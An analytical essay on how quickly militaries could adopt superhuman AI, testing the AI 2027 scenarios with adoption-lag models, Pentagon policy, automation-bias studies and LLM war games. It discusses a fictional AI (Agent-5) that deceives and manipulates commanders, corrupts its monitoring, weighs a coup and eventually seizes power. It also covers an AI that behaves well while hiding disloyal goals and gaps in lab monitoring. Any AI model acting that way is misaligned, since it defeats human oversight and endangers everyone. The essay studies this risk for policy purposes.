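If the United States gets superhuman AI first, its military lead equals its lead in AI plus the PLA's adoption time, minus its own adoption time. In the race ending of AI 2027, DeepCent is three months behind in November 2027, and American commanders speed up deployment about six months after superintelligence. The PLA would have to adopt its own AI in about three months to deploy it as soon as the Americans do.

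The next table instead assumes that American forces need two years, as the US Navy did for carriers in wartime. The PLA's times are illustrations, not forecasts.

| PLA's adoption time | With a 3-month American lead in AI | With a 2-year American lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | China is ahead by 3 months | The United States is ahead by 18 months |
| 24 months | The United States is ahead by 3 months | The United States is ahead by 24 months |
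| 36 months | The United States is ahead by 15 months | The United States is ahead by 36 months |

AI 2027 gives the United States only a small lead over China, so whichever army adopts AI faster is likely to have the advantage, and having the better model hardly matters. Adoption times could easily differ by six months, given how much they have varied among American programmes. With the longer lead that Aschenbrenner considers, the PLA would have to adopt AI years faster to catch up, so the race between AI companies would matter more.

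A PLA that adopted AI faster would undermine the main argument for racing in both scenarios, that the country with the best AI gets the decisive weapons. It would also change the secret bargain in the slowdown ending, where the American AI gets most of the resources in space because its side is more powerful. China could become the more powerful side by being better at manufacturing and training, even if its AI stayed a few months behind.

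The PLA might be more dangerous if it adopted AI slowly. Chinese leaders would see American forces pulling ahead while their own reforms dragged on, and they would still have today's missiles, ships and nuclear weapons. According to the Pentagon, PLA strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, China already considers going to war over the American lead in AI. Slow military adoption would give China another reason to act early, using forces that it expects to be ready for a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

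Neither government would know with much confidence how long the other would take to adopt advanced AI. CSET needed thousands of documents to establish what the PLA wanted, and still couldn't establish what it had. American intelligence agencies know more than CSET, but they would also struggle to judge how well a Chinese headquarters worked with a new AI. This makes it easier to believe the part of the race ending where Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, because the commanders may have no reliable way to find out whether the PLA could use them.

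## Would commanders hand authority to AI they cannot verify?

Governments that can't see how well a rival's forces use AI may fear that the rival is far ahead, and let their own AI make decisions sooner than they would like. This is how the fastest scenarios avoid the adoption lag. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, American commanders accept taking humans out of the loop in mid-2028, although nobody has verified Agent-5. Verifying an AI means establishing that it will do what its operators intend, including in situations where they haven't tested it.

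The scenarios don't set out their reasoning in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. The AI makes visibly better military decisions than officers do.
2. Leaders believe that a rival is already handing decisions to its own AI.
3. Human review takes time, and the side that takes too long loses the war.
4. Leaders therefore hand authority to the AI.

The conclusion also depends on how likely the AI is to turn on its owners. Suppose delegating to a loyal AI would cut the chance of losing a war from 30 to 20 percent, and a disloyal AI would be as bad as defeat. Delegation then makes sense only if the chance of disloyalty is below 12.5 percent. If a disloyal AI would be worse than defeat, as it is in the race ending, the limit is lower. Without verification, leaders would have to guess whether the chance of disloyalty was below the limit.

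### How advice becomes authority

An armed force can give AI very different amounts of power over the same decision.

| Arrangement | If the human does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing happens | Maven proposes aircraft or missiles for a target, and an operator chooses |
| Approval by default | The AI's choice normally goes ahead | Patriot air-defence batteries in 2003, where established practice favoured the automatic settings |
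| Full operational authority | The AI acts on its own decision | Israel's Harpy drone, which searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those it finds |

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot accidents in 2003, in which failures by both the machines and their crews killed three people. The scope of the task matters too. A Harpy attacks without human approval, but it targets only radars in an area that people have chosen. An AI that advises a president throughout a war could have far more influence, even with no formal authority.

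Advice can become approval by default without anybody deciding that it should. If an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day and the AI is wrong once in 100 times, she should come across an error about every two days, so she has a reason to keep looking. If it is wrong once in 10,000 times, she would have to check carefully for about 200 days to find one. Her commander may reasonably conclude that she could review 500 a day, and may reassign the analysts who used to do the work by hand, which would leave her with nobody to ask for a second opinion. If she also has to explain every rejection but no approvals, her review is close to a formality.

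Some evidence supports this pattern. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people over-rely on automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. They still gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Someone can therefore distrust an AI in general and still check it less when it sounds sure.

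Something similar happens at the top of government in *AI 2027*. Military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly from December 2027, which the scenario describes as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Commanders agree to take humans out of the loop about six months later. In the story, officials lose control by taking the AI's advice, and formally handing over authority later doesn't make much difference.

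### Is the AI visibly better?

Officers can easily tell when an AI is better at a job with quick results, such as shooting down missiles. Strategy is harder to judge because nobody can fight the same war twice with different plans. *AI 2027* describes this problem inside OpenBrain, where Agent-3 builds a strong record on short-term decisions but is less useful for those whose effects are hard to evaluate, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

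Researchers have tested language models in war games, the usual substitute for experience. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

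*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and teams simulated by language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions, and the simulated players agreed with one another too readily.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

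Newer models have replaced all of these, and a model that launches missiles in a game may give a real president more cautious advice. But the same doubt about war games weakens the case for delegation, because good results in a game don't prove that an AI would act wisely in a real war. The first premise is therefore strong for fast, repeated tasks and weak for directing a war.

### Would a rival delegate first?

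Fear of a rival can influence leaders even if it is mistaken, and Agent-5 exploits that fear in the race ending. But a government that fears an attack can still leave the final decision to people. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic launch system but built one that left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. The Chinese Communist Party also has a strong motive to keep control of such decisions. Leaders who fear a rival's AI could respond with better sensors, spare command posts or more reviewers, though these would take time to put in place.

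### Would human review lose the war?

The risk of waiting for human review depends on the decision. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a network defender may have little longer to stop an intrusion. In these cases, waiting for approval can be as bad as doing nothing, which is why navies already have guns that can fire automatically at missiles.

Decisions about a campaign allow much more time. Agent-5 thinks roughly 200 times as fast as a person, so an hour of human review equals more than eight days of its work. But ships and bombers still take hours or days to arrive, and so do the enemy's, so a general could spend an hour reviewing an invasion plan without losing much. In the war with Iran, the reported capacity to process targets already far exceeded the number of strikes, so removing the human reviewers probably would not have sped up the bombing much.

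The third premise is most convincing for defence against missiles, drone swarms and cyberattacks. It could also apply to a unit that has lost contact with headquarters, whose AI must either act alone or do nothing. The race ending depends on a much broader claim, because its AI helps run the armed forces as a whole.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The 2023 text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers human-supervised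 weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

The directive is a weaker barrier than it may seem. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. It also doesn't cover advice. An AI that recommends targets to an officer isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition, even if the officer accepts every recommendation. A headquarters could therefore go from weighing an AI's advice to approving it by default without triggering the review. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

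The rules may have loosened during 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with yearly reviews after that. The aim, as Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes it, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". On 12 June Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

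The administration still supports human control in principle. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that AI systems must be steerable and controllable and must preserve accountability under the chain of command, but the memorandum's own passage on commanders' accountability concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not the use of force. The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* was still urging the Pentagon to use the update to secure human control. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

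### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have done the most to rule out delegation to AI where nuclear weapons are concerned. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

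The Lima statement is good evidence that neither government wanted to be seen handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. But it isn't a treaty and includes no inspections. It also concerns the decision itself, whereas AI is more likely to influence the information behind it. If an AI told the President that enemy missiles would land in ten minutes, and every adviser was reading the same AI's analysis, the President would still formally decide. Both countries could keep their promise while AI shaped nearly everything their leaders knew about an attack.

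Formal delegation would be much harder to hide or explain away. The plan in *AI 2040*, which gives an aligned AI control of nuclear missiles, would contradict the Lima statement and require the United States to change its stated policy. Such a change seems unlikely in the six months between superintelligence and its military deployment in the race ending.

### Commanders' liability and testing

A commander who orders an attack has to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Commanders can also be punished for failing to prevent crimes by their troops that they knew or should have known about. A court can't punish an AI, so an officer who lets one choose targets takes on legal risk for its decisions.

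In practice, the legal risk may be modest. An American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. An officer who relied on an AI that the Pentagon had tested and approved could argue that doing so was reasonable. Once the AI had a better record than people, the officer might be in more trouble for ignoring its advice than for following it. Liability therefore slows delegation mostly while the AI is still unproven.

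Testing rules have a similar weakness. The 2023 directive requires realistic testing of weapons, and a significant software change can require more. This should be an obstacle when developers update a model every few months, but the Pentagon has cut its testing staff, and a government in a hurry could accept the supplier's own test results. Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight instead of removing them, because trust will determine how widely the armed forces use AI. He is probably right about a force that has time to choose, but a frightened government might deploy the AI anyway and hope to trust it later.

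### How people respond to AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on over-reliance in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden.

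In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was well tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. This supports the idea that a little knowledge makes people readier to follow an AI, although the differences are small. The figures include people who switched to a correct answer, so they measure reliance and not only mistakes. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than a coin toss, so many had good reason to want advice.

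Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the civilians. Counting only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the source was well tested.

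The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds. The true figure is probably much lower, because the researchers seem to have counted rounds in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, which isn't a sign of distrust. The cadets' 516 rounds are about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

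The West Point result is encouraging about training, but it comes from cadets who spent about 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. It doesn't show how a tired officer would treat an AI that had been right for months. The cadets responded sensibly to a label saying an AI had tested well, so they would presumably also trust a superhuman AI that passed every test, even if the tests could not detect disloyalty.

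Too little trust in a system can also kill people. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe how the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. An armed force that kept humans in charge of everything would keep making some errors that a good AI could prevent. Kahn and colleagues also warn that over-reliance erodes a user's real control over a system. A rule requiring a human to approve each action is therefore not enough by itself.

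### Hurried approval in recent wars

The best-known wartime example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had decided to accept.

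If the later account is right, the important human decision was where to set the threshold. One commander's choice could affect many strikes, however carefully other officers checked each name. Setting the threshold is also a form of delegation, and measuring the seconds spent on each approval would not capture it.

The 5,000 targets a day credited to Claude in the war with Iran amount to one every 17 seconds, day and night. Before computer vision, staff processed fewer than 100 a day, according to Steckler. Central Command has not published the number of reviewers. If five were on duty at all times, each would have under a minute and a half per target, while 50 would have more than 14 minutes each. The figures are evidence of strong pressure to review quickly, but they don't prove that anybody approved strikes without thinking.

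### What the laboratories can verify

By late 2026, AI companies were fairly open about the limits of their monitoring. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's monitoring used tools that read a model's internal activity, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He added that the good behaviour a model learned in training often carried over poorly to new situations.

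In October the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Also in October, Google described a training mistake that had made one model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

These admissions make the companies more believable, and monitoring is improving. But the admissions concern models that are weaker than the superhuman AI in the scenarios and run on the companies' own computers. A military would have to monitor its AI on classified networks, with fewer outside experts and while under enemy attack.

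More testing would give commanders only limited assurance. If an AI made no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, testers could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below about one in 1,000. That figure would apply in a war only if the war resembled the trials and the AI had no hidden goal that would make it act differently when the stakes were real. In *AI 2027*, researchers cannot tell whether Agent-3 behaves well because it shares its makers' goals or because it is waiting for a better moment to act against them.

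The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether evidence about a risk will arrive before governments have committed themselves. For military AI, it might not. Users could discover a hidden flaw in an AI office assistant after some embarrassing mistakes, but a flaw in an AI that commands forces might first appear during a war, when commanders could no longer manage without it.

### Could a superhuman adviser earn their trust?

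*AI 2027* answers most of these objections. In the scenario, Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else, spends hours a day with senior officials and produces evidence that it is safe. Sceptics often soften after long conversations with it. The scenario compares losing access to Agent-5 to working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Leaders who relied on it that much might not care much about a directive or a laboratory's warning.

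The scenario's account of human behaviour is believable. Voters and officials already trust advisers whose motives they can't verify, and an adviser who had been right every day for six months would be very hard to ignore. Many leaders already want to believe the AI is safe, so the scenario doesn't need it to hypnotise anybody.

A good record is much weaker evidence of loyalty than of competence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is disloyal. If a loyal AI and a patient disloyal one would both behave perfectly for six months, six perfect months should leave the estimate at 10 percent. The record would show that the AI was competent, which the official could easily mistake for loyalty. To learn about loyalty, the government would need evidence that a disloyal AI could not easily produce, such as results from reliable tools for reading its goals.

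Persuading the leaders also wouldn't settle how much authority the AI got. A president who trusted Agent-5 could follow its advice the same day, and within months headquarters staff could be approving its recommendations by default. Letting it direct forces without human approval would require new orders and rules for using force, and thousands of officers would have to work under them. An AI that could talk to all those officers at once might win them over far faster than any general could. But its most impressive results would come from giving advice, and it would have almost no record of commanding forces in a war between great powers, where its mistakes would be hardest to undo.

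## What adoption lags would do to the scenario dates

Leaders who trusted an AI could order that it be put in charge of some tasks, which would avoid part of the adoption lag. For other tasks, the armed forces would still need contracts, networks, trained people and weapons. Rough estimates of how long those steps take suggest how much later the scenarios' military events might happen, and which other events would not be delayed.

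### A simple model

The model starts from the date when the AI exists and adds the time that each step of adoption takes. That time is the step's usual length divided by a speed-up, which covers both the work AI does and the urgency of a crisis:

Date of military effect = date of capability + the sum of (usual length ÷ speed-up) for every step

The table sets the lengths from earlier cases beside the figures for one illustration.

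| Step | Time in earlier cases | Usual length in the illustration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and funding | 2 to 3 months for an OTA agreement; 22 to 26 months for a new programme's budget | 12 months | 10 |
| Networks and security approval | 12 to 18 months for an authority to operate; about 5 years from JADC2's goals to a first working connection | 24 months | 10 |
| Training and doctrine | 20 months for Strategic Air Command under LeMay; about 2 years for US carriers in wartime | 24 months | 2 |
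| Production | 13 months for about 9,000 MRAPs; 27 months to the first factory-built CCA and about 54 more to the 150th | 36 months | 3 |

The speed-ups are guesses. They are highest for contracts and networks, because much of that work is paperwork and code, and lowest for training, because soldiers practise at human speed however capable the AI is.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in December 2027, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Contracts would then take 1.2 months, networks 2.4, training 12 and production 12. Done one after another, these steps would take 27.6 months, so the military effect would come in spring 2030. At the ordinary pace, they would take eight years and finish at the end of 2035.

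The whole process goes only about 3.5 times faster, although two of the four steps go ten times faster. Even if contracts and networks took no time, training and production would still need 24 months. Aschenbrenner discusses the same bottleneck for partly automated jobs, and computer engineers call it Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed-up for contracts saves 18 days, while doubling it for training saves six months. The time a step still takes matters more than its speed-up, so a short step that AI can't help with may add little delay.

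Armed forces can also do some steps at the same time. If training and production overlap completely, the total falls to 15.6 months, and the effect comes in spring 2029. Complete overlap is optimistic because some faults appear only when crews use the real equipment, though they can learn a lot in simulators. If training could start only halfway through production, the total would be 21.6 months, and the effect would come in autumn 2029.

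### Trying other numbers

Each row below changes the illustration in one respect and leaves the other figures alone.

| Change | Training and production overlap | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| Production goes 5 times faster | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| Training goes 4 times faster | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| Production goes 5 times faster and training 4 times | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
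| Networks go only 2 times faster | January 2030 | January 2031 |
| Contracts and networks are ready before the AI arrives | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Leaders take 26 months to decide, as with MRAP | Spring 2031 | Spring 2032 |

*AI 2027* assumes a fivefold speed-up in converting factories. A fourfold speed-up in training is near the top of the range that wartime cases support. When the two steps overlap, speeding up only one saves no time, because the other still takes a year.

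The network figure is probably the most doubtful, because it covers radios as well as software. If half of the 24 months were software work that AI finished almost at once, and the other half were equipment work that went twice as fast, the step would take six months instead of 2.4, adding about 3.6 months to the dates in the first row.

Indecision like that over MRAP vehicles could add more time than any of the technical steps. The persuasive AI in the race ending would help most by reducing this indecision. Preparation also helps, as when the Army Air Forces formed an atomic bomber unit before the bomb existed, but it saves only 3.6 months in the illustration because the steps it shortens are already brief.

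In the model, the military effect would arrive by mid-2028 only if training went 10 times faster and production 15 times faster, with complete overlap. The slowdown ending allows one month between superintelligence and a robot army, less than the illustration allows for contracts alone. The army's builders could have started with Safer-3 in February 2028, but that would add only two months.

In the model, a whole force needs new weapons, but cyber operations don't require a factory or thousands of retrained troops. The Army's Task Force Lexington took about six months to get supervised agents onto a live network. At that pace, an effort that began in December 2027 would finish around June 2028, so the race ending's timing is quite reasonable for hacking and for advice to headquarters.

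### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

*AI 2027* treats bottlenecks with some care when it describes its fictional AI lab, OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research becomes only four times faster, because coding is just one part of it and the other parts limit the pace. The scenario offers no similar estimate for an army, where AI can do less of the work.

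In its August 2026 forecast, AI Futures Project added a bottleneck missing from its earlier calculations, the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast progress less likely. One forecaster, Brendan Halstead, also gave a 25 percent chance that unforeseen steps would stretch the last phase of progress to at least six months. Allowing for unforeseen steps seems sensible in a process with many steps, and military adoption has more steps that people must perform in person than AI development does.

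AI can shorten individual tasks, as with the report to Congress that GenAI.mil reportedly helped staff draft 40 times faster. But suppose a contract usually takes 12 months, with nine spent on drafting and three spent waiting for committees. If AI makes the drafting 40 times faster and the wait stays the same, the contract takes about 3.2 months. That is less than a fourfold speed-up, well short of the tenfold one in the illustration, although it would delay the final date by only two months.

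### The argument over slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even very capable AI to change society gradually. They made the case in an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and restated it in a newsletter of the same name. In their view, benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, so faster development doesn't necessarily mean faster effects. Many limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws and organisations, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

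In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the product; in adaptation, they and their organisations change how they work. In these terms, most of GenAI.mil's users are early adopters, and a new doctrine would be adaptation.

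Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence mainly from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers had to prove each version reasonably safe before they could test the next one more widely. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

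AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most cautious. One study found that 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis detector. In another survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. AI Futures Project also thinks its scenario requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. Once the companies have superintelligence, they can use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

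The reply is convincing about the companies, which face little regulation and already use their own models. For the military, it cites the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies, which are evidence of access but not of use. The doctors are a better analogy for part of the problem, since a staff officer can consult a chatbot without asking permission, much as a doctor can without asking the hospital. The analogy doesn't extend to an artillery crew, which can't privately adopt a new way of choosing targets.

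Competition in war favours the aggressive adopter. One well-prepared corps or cyber unit could show what was possible and embarrass the others into copying it. But an operation that needs several services can go only as fast as the slowest of them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem closer to the truth about joint operations and troop training, while AI Futures Project seems closer about hacking and advice.

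AI Futures Project also points out that self-driving cars needed decades of testing partly because their software learned so inefficiently, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. An AI that learned more efficiently could master a military task from much less experience. Many of Maven's exercises went into teaching the AI, and a more efficient AI would need fewer of these, though it would still have to convince its users.

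The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both contributed to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans do, but faster and cheaper, and that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. However, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a lab could build strong AGI without years of feedback from real use.

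In the model's terms, they agree that the speed-ups are small for today's AI and would be large for strong AGI in wide use. They disagree about whether strong AGI could arrive first and then speed up its own deployment. Asterisk also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as admitting they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027* may end up with an inconsistent muddle. The model might have this problem if it combines a superintelligence in 2027 with a two-year training programme, since an AI that intelligent could find ways to fight that needed little training. The objection is fair, and a force built entirely from new robots would partly escape the lag. But the inconsistency disappears if each step has its own speed-up. Someone can believe that AI can write code a thousand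 times faster without believing that a brigade can rehearse a thousand times faster.

The joint statement also says that even in 2029 AI may be too unreliable for high-assurance work, where failure is unacceptable. Models have since improved faster than its AI 2027 signatories expected. All the signatories said that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons. That is a recommendation, and in the race ending leaders ignore similar advice.

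### Which dates move

The next table applies the illustration to the main events. The ranges run from complete overlap to one step after another.

| Event | Scenario's date | Date with the lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coders | March 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI matches the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Superintelligence, race ending | December 2027 | Unchanged |
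| Effective AI cyberattacks, slowdown ending | February 2028 | Little change |
| AI runs much of the existing force, race ending | From mid-2028 | Spring 2029, with no new weapons to build |
| New arsenals, race ending | 2029 | Spring 2029 to spring 2030 |
| Robot army, slowdown ending | May 2028 | Summer 2029 to summer 2030 |
| US arsenal obsolete, *Situational Awareness* | Early 2030s | Spring 2032 to spring 2033 |

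Slow adoption by the Pentagon wouldn't change the research dates, because OpenBrain can reach them without the military using its products. The company needs chips, electricity and money, and private investors and customers supply most of the money. Slow adoption would make military sales harder, but it wouldn't stop Agent-3 from helping to build Agent-4.

Adoption lags would hardly change the date of the race ending's new arsenals. *AI 2027* puts them in 2029, which fairly fast adoption could achieve. The slowdown ending's robot army would arrive over a year later, and so would any military dominance that depends on fielded weapons, because a country can't use an arsenal it is still building. Aschenbrenner's date would barely change, assuming superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, because "early 2030s" already leaves room for a lag of this size.

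### Does a lag help people stay in control?

In *AI 2027*, officials probably lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027 by relying on Agent-5's advice. Commanders put the AI in charge of much of the force about six months later, so slow procurement wouldn't prevent the earlier loss of control.

But Agent-5 doesn't yet have physical power. It could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but decides against it because people could probably still "pull the plug". Earlier in the story, officials and OpenBrain agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. If that failed, a president could send troops to cut the power, as long as their orders didn't pass through the AI. With the illustrated lags, people would keep this ability to shut the AI down 10 to 22 months longer than if it ran the force from mid-2028.

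The extra time would matter only if someone found a reason to act during it. Suppose researchers had a 3 percent chance each month, a number invented for illustration, of producing convincing evidence that Agent-5 was disloyal. The chance would be 26 percent over 10 months and 49 percent over 22 months. In the story, the monthly chance might be close to zero, because Agent-5 has corrupted the monitoring system. The extra time would also help the AI, since public trust in *AI 2027* grows with every week that passes without a betrayal.

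Slow military adoption would not necessarily delay the AI's other sources of power either. Civilian factories could keep producing robots while the infantry waited for training manuals, and robots built to carry steel could also block people from entering a building. The scenario estimates that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year. In the scenario, the AI finally kills people with biological weapons, which require a laboratory but no army. It would still need enough robots to run the power stations afterwards, so slow factory construction would protect people better than slow military training.

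An adoption lag weakens the idea that nothing could help after December 2027, though it doesn't make the warning about that month wrong. People would be physically able to stop the AI for longer, but they would be less and less inclined to do it.

### The starting date keeps moving

All these dates start from December 2027, and the forecasters have revised their expectations for AI three times in 2026.

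The newest revision, from August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier. AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in its scenario. At 75 percent of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Daniel Kokotajlo's figures for another method point to a later date, about May 2028. He estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The date is sensitive to his guess about today's gain, which he thought could be as low as 4 percent.

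The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. They don't cover adoption, so anyone using them for a military forecast has to add the lag separately.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than the two forecasters expected. Their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

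AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) put the median AGI date at December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. Their medians were 2028 and 2031 when the scenario appeared in April 2025. Applying the April 2026 change to the January medians gives about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. A reader's comment on a forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's August median less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029.

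Adding the illustrated lags to the April medians puts the military effect between late 2030 and late 2031 in Kokotajlo's forecast, and between late 2034 and late 2035 in Lifland's. The dates would be later if the forces needed superintelligence and not just AGI.

The uncertainty about when AI will arrive is larger than the adoption lag. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reported that changing one assumption in the group's earlier model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August version relies less on that assumption. Still, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, a shift longer than the 15.6-month lag in the faster illustration.

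The lag also depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2033, the Army may already have finished the network it plans to complete in 2032, and officers will have had several more years of practice with weaker models. The remaining lag could then be much shorter than if AGI arrived in 2027, and armed forces might change more suddenly.

### Catching up, striking first and slowing down

An adoption lag would give a rival time to catch up. If DeepCent stayed three months behind and American forces took 15.6 months to adopt the first Agent-5, China would have an equally good AI about a year before those forces finished. Chinese spies could also study American prototypes and exercises, and Chinese factories could copy what worked. America's AI would have improved by then, but better designs would help only if American factories could switch to them without starting over.

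A rival might prefer to use the adoption lag to attack. In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80 percent of American AI chips, while the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. Both attacks would use existing weapons, so neither would have to wait for militaries to adopt AI. Slow adoption by the Pentagon wouldn't delay the research milestones, but a war over Taiwan could, because new chips would stop arriving.

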